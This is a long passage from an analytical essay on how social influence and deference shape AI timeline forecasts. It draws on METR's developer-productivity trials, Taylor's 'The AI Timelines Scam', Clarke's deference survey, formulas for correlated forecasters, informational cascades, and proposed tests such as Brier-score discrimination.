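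AI researchers also have reason to discount dissent because past dissenters were often wrong. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that people who worked on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, put up with decades of scepticism before their methods succeeded. Many have since shown that neural networks could do things they had been told were impossible. When someone tells them that AI can't predict crime or job performance, they tend to assume that the critic is another uninformed outsider who will soon be proved wrong. The sceptics' poor record is a fair reason to doubt new sceptics, but it doesn't answer their specific objections.

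### Repetition

A date can seem better established each time someone repeats it. A forecaster publishes a wide probability distribution, and readers remember one year from it, which is easy to repeat. They start planning around that year, and newcomers hear the plans without seeing the distribution. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true if they have heard it before.

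Putting a guess into a model can have a similar effect. A forum critic of *AI 2027* asked why it estimated that one stage of progress would take about 2 to 15 years if humans did the research, rather than 2 to 15 months or 20 to 150 years. In the critic's view, the model restates its makers' intuitions without making them more correct. A defender replied that the estimates were grounded in recent progress, and that AI had repeatedly done within years or months what people had called decades away. That is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't explain why the range should be 2 to 15 years. A reader who sees only the model's output could easily mistake it for a measurement.

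Urgency can spread even if nobody's forecast changes. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* argues that extra safety work does more good in scenarios where there is little time, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Someone who sees only a 20% chance of AI arriving within five years might therefore still plan for that scenario. If they think their work would be five times as valuable in that case, the early scenario gets a weight of 1.0 (0.2 × 5) and the later ones 0.8 (0.8 × 1). Friends who watch this person abandon every long-term project will probably conclude, wrongly, that they expect AI within five years.

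### Misjudging AI's effect on one's own work

Lab staff could also be sincerely wrong about how much AI is speeding them up. The best evidence that people make this mistake comes from programmers outside the labs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial of the AI tools available from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, which they had already worked on for an average of five years.

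The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because the programmers had described each task before the flip, they could not save the easy ones for AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined AI's effect as:

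change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time. The researchers also adjusted for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
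| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

At these rates, a task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the programmer would believe it had taken about 48. The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. They misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, and they may have mistaken this for speed.

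The machine-learning experts, who included staff from frontier labs, overestimated AI despite knowing the technology well. But the economists, who were mostly academics and doctoral students, overestimated it by just as much, so closeness to the labs can't be the main explanation for this mistake.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 newcomers were an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

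METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than it had measured, because by then many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Self-selection kept the most enthusiastic users of AI out of the sample, whereas at a lab it may bring them in.

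TFD (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarised the experiment as suggesting that recent models caused "material acceleration", while warning that the method had become unreliable. The full update had called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. A single careless retelling could leave out the report's warning.

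People's estimates of how much AI helps them can be wrong by about 40 percentage points, as they were in early 2025. Nobody has shown that lab staff make an error that large today. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI had tripled their speed. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR checked the seven respondents who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

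METR's own staff have strong social ties to the labs, but they gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey of how much AI helped their own work. METR tentatively suggests that they remembered the earlier trial and corrected for it, although they may also do different work or have overcorrected. METR's staff don't all agree about the labs, however. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

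### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019, well before any of these measurements, Jessica Taylor published an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*, which argued that social pressures were making people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) too soon. Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Optimistic predictions bring in money. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.
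2. Fear of a rival brings in more. American claims of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped justify building more nuclear weapons, and fear of Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer project could serve the same purpose for AI. Some people in AI safety similarly argued that they had to build AGI first, because others would build it unsafely, and that they had to discuss strategy in private.
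3. The field discourages critics. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965. When Gary Marcus criticised deep learning in 2018, researchers replied that everyone already knew its limits, that he had no alternative to offer, or that he should raise his concerns within the field. If critics must always propose another route to AGI, Taylor argued, the story that AGI is coming survives every criticism.
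4. Some of the reasons for short timelines are secret. Taylor described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but would not share many of its reasons, because they might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, one "that can't be disproven".

She concluded that these pressures distorted estimates, especially towards early dates, and that people were "being duped into believing a lie". To show how far the belief had spread, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

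Her complaint about secrecy applies most directly to forecasters near the labs. People with important inside information and people who had only absorbed a mood would both say that they couldn't share their reasons, so the claim to have secret reasons is very weak evidence for either. As a partial remedy, one participant in the LessWrong discussion of the essay suggested that forecasters publish their whole probability distribution and state how much of it depended on arguments they were withholding.

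Another participant described how badly outsiders can go wrong when they guess at secret reasons. In this account, the United States claimed that the Space Shuttle would save money, although the calculations obviously didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for the Shuttle, so they built a copy. A forecaster who takes a lab's confidence as proof that it has seen something extraordinary is making a similar inference.

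Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Taylor in the same discussion. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people the essay criticised were AI professors. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressures towards long timelines, and argued that evidence people could find whether or not a hypothesis was true should not change anyone's mind. He proposed asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally convincing essay for the other side without lying.

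Alexander was right that the essay never establishes which way the pressures push overall. Other participants said that long timelines were then the respectable view in AI, partly because researchers remembered earlier booms that had ended in lost funding. The doctoral student described the same pressure years later, when telling Field and colleagues that academics might look like crackpots. Zachary Lipton, one of the professors who had criticised Marcus, said in the discussion that the essay had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus.

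His point about nonprofits is less persuasive. Another participant noted that think tanks and universities benefit when a technology looks both promising and dangerous, because governments then need their advice. Nonprofit staff have more reason than a lab to warn of danger, though less reason to promise profits. They can also pick up a lab's expectations from friends, even without a financial incentive.

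Taylor wrote that she would have published a different essay, or none, if she had been convinced by the technical arguments that AGI would arrive soon. Her account of the social pressures is therefore no substitute for assessing those arguments. Six years later, a participant in the discussion admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact in 2019. Whatever their incentives, AI's boosters had been right that people were underestimating that impact.

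More recent critics focus less on money and more on belonging. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the people promoting short timelines seemed like "a niche subculture" rather than a scientific community. The critic described members "saying increasingly small numbers to each other", from ten years down to two, and building up one another's excitement or anxiety. An opponent called this uncharitable and replied that the three most cited AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, also had relatively short timelines. The critic countered that Sutskever had given no date, and that Bengio and Hinton had both said 5 to 20 years in 2023, but Bengio with 95% confidence and Hinton with 50%.

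Shrinking estimates of the years remaining are weak evidence of groupthink. Someone who predicted 2028 in 2018 and never changed their mind would have gone from "ten years" to "two years" by now. It would be more worrying if the predicted year itself kept moving closer and nobody could say why. Another critic made a similar complaint on LessWrong, that many people with short timelines could repeat the arguments but not discuss them in any depth. A participant replied that it was normal to learn from other people's arguments and that most people did check whether they made sense.

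After a burst of viral posts about AI, the online magazine UnHerd raised the possibility of "social contagion" and borrowed AI researcher François Chollet's phrase "mass psychosis". Contagion could cause such a burst, but an impressive new model would also cause one.

### Which way the influence ran

Optimism could also spread from the forecasters to the labs, the reverse of the direction assumed so far. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the rationalist community, had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent years warning about the technology, so if Altman was right, the warnings helped create the labs. *AI 2027* is a more recent example. Lab researchers played its tabletop exercise, and its creators presented their work at OpenAI.

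Alternatively, labs and forecasters may have got their expectations from the same place. Many of them belonged to the same circles before the labs became rich, including the household behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. People who had read the same essays and attended the same meetings in the 2010s later took jobs at labs and in forecasting. Their agreement may date from before they took those jobs, in which case neither group need have persuaded the other.

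The current agreement between lab staff and forecasters does not help determine which of these explanations is true. The two groups should agree if labs influenced forecasters, if forecasters influenced labs, or if both learned their views from an older community. If the chance of agreement is 90% in each case, the likelihood ratio between any two explanations is 90/90, or 1, so the agreement does not change their relative odds. The groups would also agree if they had each read the public evidence and understood it correctly.

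Kokotajlo published his 2021 scenario before joining OpenAI, so the company did not first teach him to expect fast progress, but the job could still have changed his dates or made him more certain. Outside forecasts can also influence people at the labs, who then influence other forecasters. A lab researcher might find an outside scenario convincing and tell a second forecaster that people at the lab expect superhuman AI in 2027. This would sound like inside information to the second forecaster, but the researcher would only be passing on the first forecaster's guess.

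### The certainty trough

Forecasters might even be more certain than the lab staff they listen to. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance, proposed that the people most certain about a technology are those who are committed to it but don't build it, because they see mostly the finished results. The people who make it have doubts because they know about its shortcuts and failures, and people who are far from it or hostile to it also have doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the middle group sits in a dip, which is the trough.

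Independent forecasters with friends at the labs could be in that middle group. Lab researchers watch training runs go wrong and agents make foolish decisions. Forecasters who are their friends may hear about a surprising success but not about the failures before it. If so, forecasters near the labs would be surer of short timelines than the researchers are, and closer contact with the work would make them less sure.

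The evidence for this is thin. Galanos found that public figures without technical expertise, rather than AI specialists, drove much of the talk of utopia and doom in the 2010s. This fits the idea that makers are more cautious, but many of those figures had no close ties to the laboratories. The low estimates from METR's staff count against the idea, although the survey asked about their own productivity, not timelines.

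Lahsen's study of climate modellers, *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), found two problems with MacKenzie's certainty trough. It was often hard to tell the producers of climate models from the users, and the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings. Both problems apply to AI. METR's staff use the labs' models but also produce measurements that lab researchers follow, and the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own work even though nobody was closer to it. Field and colleagues did find that lab researchers were more confident than university researchers about automating AI research, but they did not compare either group with outsiders who have close ties to the labs, the group MacKenzie's hypothesis predicts would be most certain.

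## When many forecasts rest on a few sources

Suppose ten forecasters each have dinner with the same lab employee, who tells them that superhuman AI is about three years away. Each adjusts the date a little and publishes a forecast. Averaging the ten forecasts reduces the errors the forecasters made separately, but not the employee's error, which they all share. Someone who reads all ten learns little more than what the employee believes, even if the forecasts seem independent.

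Forecasters defer when they move their forecasts towards someone else's because that person seems to know better. This is often sensible, since few people have time to study AI progress closely. Similarly, most patients who follow a doctor's advice don't check the doctor's reasoning. Deference becomes a problem when readers can't tell which forecasts involve it, or whom the forecasters deferred to.

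### Who defers to whom

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quoted a timeline had worked one out for themselves. If so, people were treating one another's dates as separate evidence when the dates all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that this would make them overconfident, and that people who mostly talked to one another would settle on similar dates for no good reason. Clarke asked people to say where their dates came from. For example, someone who used Ajeya Cotra's forecast because she seemed to have thought about it most should say so, instead of saying "median 2040".

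Ten was a guess, but Clarke also surveyed people that month about whom they relied on. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports answers from 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, who named the three people they deferred to most, in order, and could include themselves. "Myself" and Cotra were the two most common answers, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. Giving first choices more points than third choices changed the order only slightly.

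Even this short list overstates the number of separate sources. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Three of the five people named most often (Kokotajlo, Christiano and Karnofsky) have also worked at OpenAI or sat on its board.

The survey has serious limits. Anyone could answer it, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who thinks about timelines. Clarke did not ask how much weight respondents gave each person they named. The number who named themselves may also be too high, because having your own view is more impressive than borrowing one. One LessWrong user thought they had probably claimed an independent view, but admitted it would have come at least as much from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs" as from evaluating the evidence.

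Clarke found more variety in the names than expected, but suspected that some of the less popular people named were themselves deferring to the popular ones. The survey could not detect this, because it recorded whom respondents deferred to but not whom those people deferred to in turn. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they have much more hands-on experience with the latest AI. Kokotajlo defers to Greenblatt on some questions too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated how quickly AI's boost to the speed of lab programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. Deference made his estimate more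 cautious, but a reader who treats Cotra and Kokotajlo as independent sources may be counting Greenblatt's opinion twice.

Forecasters also reuse each other's models and measurements. The AI Futures Project built its forecasting model using METR's measurements of time horizons. METR reported in February 2026 that one of its researchers had published a timeline model, a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. If the two models give similar dates, that is partly because one is based on the other and both rely on METR's data. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relied on the same METR report about Anthropic.

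### Independent impressions

In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) offered terms for keeping track of deference. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe, though it can include their arguments if you find them convincing. Your all-things-considered view also takes into account what other people believe and how far you trust their judgement. Aird recommends tracking both and making clear which one you are reporting, but acting on the all-things-considered view.

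An all-things-considered view is usually the better one to ask for if you consult only one person. Combining several people's all-things-considered views is risky, because each may already take the others into account. Suppose Maya's independent impression is that transformative AI will arrive in 2028, Tom's is 2040 and Lucy's is 2044. Maya publishes her date first. Tom respects her, so he publishes 2034, halfway between her date and his own. Lucy then averages her own date with the two published ones and publishes 2035. A reader who averages the three published dates gets 2032, while the average of the three independent impressions is about 2037.

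Maya's opinion now makes up two-thirds of the reader's average, although the reader thinks it makes up one-third. The three forecasters also seem to be approaching a consensus, because their published dates are only seven years apart, while their independent impressions were 16 years apart. None of them has learned anything new about AI or done anything unreasonable.

Some forecasters try to prevent this. One, who put a 50% chance on full automation of AI research within five years, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he usually states probabilities close to his independent impression to avoid starting a chain of deference. He said his median would be somewhat later if he took other people's views into account. But he added that his independent impression was hard to separate from those views, since he had formed it by talking to many people.

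Readers of *Independent impressions* had the same doubt, and one predicted that the two kinds of belief would "bleed into each other". People can also defer to an expert's argument without realizing it. If an expert says that AI is five years away for some technical reason, a listener may think the reason persuaded them when it was mostly their trust in the expert. The listener may also never hear the opposing reasons, because people who find those persuasive are less likely to become experts on short timelines.

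### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information is lost when sources share their mistakes. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

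effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

To see why, suppose that each forecaster's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero). The average of *n* independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between forecasters' errors adds a term for every pair of forecasters, which raises the variance to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent forecasters whose average would have that variance.

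| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between them, 20 forecasters provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2. In general, the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

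Suppose the employee's estimate is typically off by four years, and each of the ten forecasters at dinner makes adjustments that add a separate error of about two years. The variances are 16 and 4, so 16/20 of each forecaster's error variance is shared and ρ is 0.8. Averaging the ten forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones. One forecaster alone would typically be wrong by about 4.5 years, and the average of all ten by about 4.

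A less accurate outsider can be more useful. Averaging one of the ten forecasters with another reduces the typical error from 4.5 years to 4.2. Averaging the same forecaster with an outsider reduces it to 3.5, even if the outsider's typical error is 5.5 years, as long as the outsider's errors are unrelated to the employee's. So a sceptical professor with a worse record than the Berkeley forecasters could still improve a forecast more than another Berkeley forecaster would, if the professor's errors really are independent of theirs.

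Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AI timelines. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites measurements of agreement in other fields. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other researchers found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These numbers can't all go straight into the formula, which requires the correlation between errors, because two excellent forecasters will agree closely when both are nearly right. Estimating the correlation between errors takes many questions with known answers, and nobody yet knows when AI will surpass the best human researchers.

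Forecasters' errors can also be correlated when no one defers to anyone else. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts who never talk to one another still have correlated opinions because they see the same evidence and weigh it similarly. Two forecasters who have never met will make similar mistakes if they both extrapolate the same misleading METR graph. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), people's predictions become more closely correlated when they can see one another's, and the group's accuracy can fall.

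### How rational people can copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a whole population can copy an early mistake even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in. In the paper's model, people decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

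To apply this to timelines, suppose people must publicly say whether AI will arrive "early" or "late". Before anyone sees any evidence, the two answers are equally likely to be right, and each person's private evidence points to the right one 75% of the time.

1. Ann goes first. Her evidence points to early, so she says "early".
2. Bob can work out what Ann's evidence was. If his also points to early, he agrees with her. If it points to late, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "early".
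3. Carol's evidence points to late. But Ann's evidence certainly pointed to early and Bob's probably did, so their two answers are about 4.2 times as likely if early is right. Carol's own evidence is only 3 times as likely if late is right. Early still has a 58% chance, so she says "early" too.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have said "early" whatever her evidence was, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in exactly the position she was in, and he also says "early". So does everyone after him.

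This is an informational cascade. From Carol onwards, people's private evidence has no effect on what they say, so nobody else can learn from it. If each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, the crowd eventually settles on the right answer 81% of the time and on the wrong one 19% of the time. A thousand people do only slightly better than one person acting alone. If nine of them had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right 95% of the time.

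A well-informed first forecaster can make later forecasts worse. If everyone knows that Ann's evidence is slightly better than theirs, Bob should copy her even when his own evidence disagrees, which starts a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that everyone after Bob would be better off if Ann were slightly less well informed than the rest, because Bob would then follow his own evidence and reveal it. A forecaster with a reputation for knowing people at the labs could have the same effect, even if those contacts provide only a little extra information.

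### How well the model fits AI forecasting

People who give dates reveal more than people who say "early" or "late". If Carol moved her forecast from 2028 to 2029 because of her evidence, others could see that she had found some reason for doubt. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range, the group generally converges on the right answer. People lose some of this protection when they round their views to "short timelines" or to a single year.

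Forecasters also publish their reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares the standard model, in which people see only earlier people's choices, with one in which they also see the evidence behind those choices. When people can see the evidence, it keeps accumulating and they eventually get the answer right. The AI Futures Project puts its model online and lets readers change the assumptions, which is much more informative than publishing only a date. A critic can reject one number without having to accept or dismiss the whole forecast.

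Publishing reasons helps less when the important evidence is secret. Because of Anthropic's redactions, for example, readers of METR's assessment could see its conclusion more clearly than the reasons for it. Publishing reasons also doesn't make evidence independent. If a hundred people publish careful arguments based on the same graph, readers can check each argument, but all of the arguments still depend on that graph.

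Public argument and new evidence can break a cascade. The early agreement rests on only one or two people's evidence, however many others have copied it, so a small amount of new public information can overturn it. In the 1992 model, publishing an average of one extra piece of evidence per 1,000 people raises the chance of ending up right from 81% to 86%, and publishing ten raises it to 98%. A well-informed dissenter can also break a cascade, unless social pressure keeps them quiet.

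AI forecasters get new public evidence every time a lab releases a model. Several well-known ones moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in the first months of 2026, so they weren't stuck in one permanent cascade. But sudden shifts like these could come from either new evidence or a series of short, fragile cascades. Overall, the strict cascade model fits AI forecasting badly, because forecasters mostly argue from evidence they openly share. The greater danger is that readers mistake one piece of shared evidence for several independent ones.

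### Why repetition inflates confidence

The rational people in a cascade don't make that mistake. The thousandth person is no more confident than Carol was, because they know that nearly everyone before them was copying. Real readers rarely know who copied whom, so they can make the mistake more easily.

Suppose a lab employee whose claims of this kind are right 75% of the time says that AI will arrive early. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 75% on hearing it. But suppose the reader hears it from five forecasters who all got it from her, and treats them as five independent sources. Each one multiplies the odds by 3, so the reader ends up with odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6% sure.

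The reader is too confident even if the employee turns out to be right. If she makes 100 such claims, about 25 will be wrong, and the reader will have been 99.6% sure of all 100. Someone who looks only at the other 75 will think the reader had excellent judgement. Likewise, if superhuman AI does arrive in 2027, that alone won't show that the people who were nearly certain of the date had enough evidence to justify their certainty.

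## Tests that could separate information from social influence

Correct dates, early dates and agreement with lab staff can all come from either inside information or social influence. To tell the two apart, we need observations that are much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. The table lists five tests and the result expected under each hypothesis.

| Test | If closeness brings inside information | If closeness brings only social influence |
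|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Close forecasters give higher probabilities to the developments that happen than to those that don't | They say "soon" to nearly everything |
| Distance | They beat distant forecasters on the same questions, mostly over the next few months | They give earlier dates than distant forecasters but are no more accurate |
| Surprise | Newly published lab data barely moves them, because they had already adjusted | The data moves them about as much as it moves everyone else |
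| Explanation | Their dates move when evidence arrives, in both directions | Their dates follow the mood around them, and the reasons come later or not at all |
| Disclosure | Their advantage shrinks once everyone has the data | They have no advantage to lose |

Real results may be mixed, since a forecaster can get both from the same friends.

### Discrimination

Suppose several forecasters answer ten questions about the coming year, such as whether a lab will release a certain model by June. A forecaster who has absorbed a mood of urgency will say "probably" to all ten. A forecaster with inside information may know that one project is nearly finished and another has stalled, and so answer those questions differently.

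The standard way to mark such answers is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the development happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives each of the ten developments an 80% chance and seven happen, the squared error is 0.04 for each of those seven and 0.64 for each of the other three, which averages 0.22.

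| What the forecaster says | Score if all ten happen | Score if seven happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% to everything | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 90% to everything | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 90% to those that happen, 40% to those that don't | 0.01 | 0.055 |

If all ten events happen, a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones gets the same score as one who says 90% to everything, because they gave the same ten answers. If three don't happen, saying 90% to everything scores no better than saying 50% to everything, and the first forecaster's lead over one who always says 80% grows from 0.03 to 0.165. Knowledge and enthusiasm are therefore hard to tell apart when AI progress is very fast, as it has been recently. The most useful questions are about developments that people near the labs expected but that didn't happen.

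The number of failures also limits how much a good score can prove. Someone who knew that three of the ten would fail and picked three at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of picking the right ones. The chance would be 1 in 10 with one failure, and with none there would be no failures to identify.

People often make the problem worse by looking up old forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated this with two forecasters who had the same information. One made the best possible predictions, and the other, the "extremist", always predicted a value 2.5 units higher. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower (1.61 against 2.12). Ranking AI forecasters by who foresaw the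 biggest breakthroughs selects cases in the same way.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends sorting by the forecast instead of the outcome. This means taking all the developments a forecaster called 80% likely and counting how many happened. It checks calibration, which is separate from discrimination. The discriminating forecaster in the table is badly calibrated, since none of the developments they called 40% likely happened. That error is easy to correct once someone notices it, but no correction can help a forecaster who says 80% to everything tell which developments will fail.

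Even a clear lead in Brier scores may not come from inside information. *Bias, Information, Noise* (2020) used four years of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, to build a statistical model that separates three sources of accuracy: leaning less in one direction (bias), knowing more (information) and being less erratic (noise). People who work on AI forecasts full time might beat a busy professor only because they are less erratic. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the method to language models trained to forecast, and found that one training method did most to reduce bias while another did most to add information. A similar analysis of human AI forecasters would need many more settled questions than most of them have answered.

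### Distance

A fair comparison between forecasters close to AI labs and those further away has to use answers to the same question given on the same day, since someone who answers in October has seen months more public evidence than someone who answered in June.

Finance researchers have run this kind of test on stock analysts, who work for brokerages and predict companies' earnings. *The Geography of Equity Analysis* (Malloy, 2005) found that analysts based near a company predicted its earnings more accurately than other analysts did. Malloy compared each analyst's error with the average error of everyone forecasting the same company, so covering easily predicted companies gave no analyst an advantage. Local analysts' advantage was greatest for companies in small cities and remote areas. Share prices also seemed to react more when local analysts revised their forecasts, as one would expect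 if investors thought these analysts knew more.

Analysts tend to be too favorable to companies whose shares their own brokerage has helped to sell, but Malloy found this bias mostly among analysts who were far from the company. Working near a company evidently doesn't have to bias people in its favor.

Comparing short-range and long-range AI forecasts provides another clue, because inside information should help most with the next few months. Suppose forecasters close to the labs and those farther away almost agree about next spring's models but differ by 15 years on when superhuman AI will arrive. Inside information would be a poor explanation for that gap. It might come from the people they spend time with, or just from different theories about how far current methods can go.

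Another useful test would compare the same forecaster's accuracy across labs. If friends are passing on facts, someone with close friends at Anthropic and none at Google should be better at predicting Anthropic's next model than Google's. General skill would help with both predictions.

Forecasters choose where to live, however, so the near group may have been different before it moved. Pool, Stoffman and Yonker (2015), in *The People in Your Neighborhood*, dealt with a similar problem using the home addresses of about 2,000 fund managers. Among funds with a single manager, neighbours' portfolios overlapped 28% more than factors such as investment style would predict, according to the researchers' summary for the LSE's business blog. The portfolios became more similar only after the managers became neighbours, which counts against the idea that like-minded managers had chosen to live near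 each other. The trades that neighbours shared also earned more than their other trades, so they were passing on useful information and not just enthusiasm. An AI version of the study would compare the dates people forecast before and after they moved to Berkeley, then check whether the change had made them more accurate.

Even if forecasters close to AI labs were more accurate, the labs might not be the source of their advantage. Chen, Mayew and Yan (2022), in *Equity analyst social interactions and geographic information transmission*, found that analysts were more accurate when colleagues in the same office covered other companies from the same area. The benefit was greatest when, for example, analysts had little access to a company's managers. A forecaster in a shared Berkeley office might similarly learn most from the other forecasters there.

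### Surprise

When a lab publishes figures that it had kept private, a forecaster who already knew them has no reason to change their forecast. In the earlier example, a measurement is six times as likely if AI progress is fast, so a stranger who starts at 30% should move to 72% on seeing it. A forecaster who heard the number from a friend should already be at 72% and stay there. One who only noticed that the friend seemed impressed should be at 37%, and should then move up almost as much as the stranger.

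A big revision is therefore good evidence that the forecaster did not have the data. A small one is harder to interpret, because a forecaster who overreacted to the friend's mood might also be at 72% already. But if the lab's figures show that the measurement does not exist, the correct probability falls to 16%. An informed forecaster would already be at 16%, while one who relied on the friend's mood would have to make a large downward revision. So a proper test needs disappointing releases as well as impressive ones, and dated forecasts from before each release.

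Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, in *The Small World of Investing*, found signs of such early movement among fund managers. The managers placed larger bets on companies whose board members they had gone to school with. Those shares outperformed the managers' other holdings by up to 8.4% a year, and most of the gains came around company announcements. The managers seem to have bought before the news because they already had some idea of it.

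### Explanation

A forecaster who changes a predicted date should be able to say what changed their mind. For each revision, one can check when the cited evidence became available and whether it was strong enough to justify the change. If a forecaster cites a benchmark result from May for a revision they made in March, something else must have caused the revision. Outsiders can also check whether the same evidence would change their own forecasts by a similar amount.

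The direction of the revisions is informative too. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that AI will surpass the best human researchers by 2030, and thinks it equally likely that this spring's results will raise or lower the figure. If good results would raise it to 40%, bad ones must lower it to 20%:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

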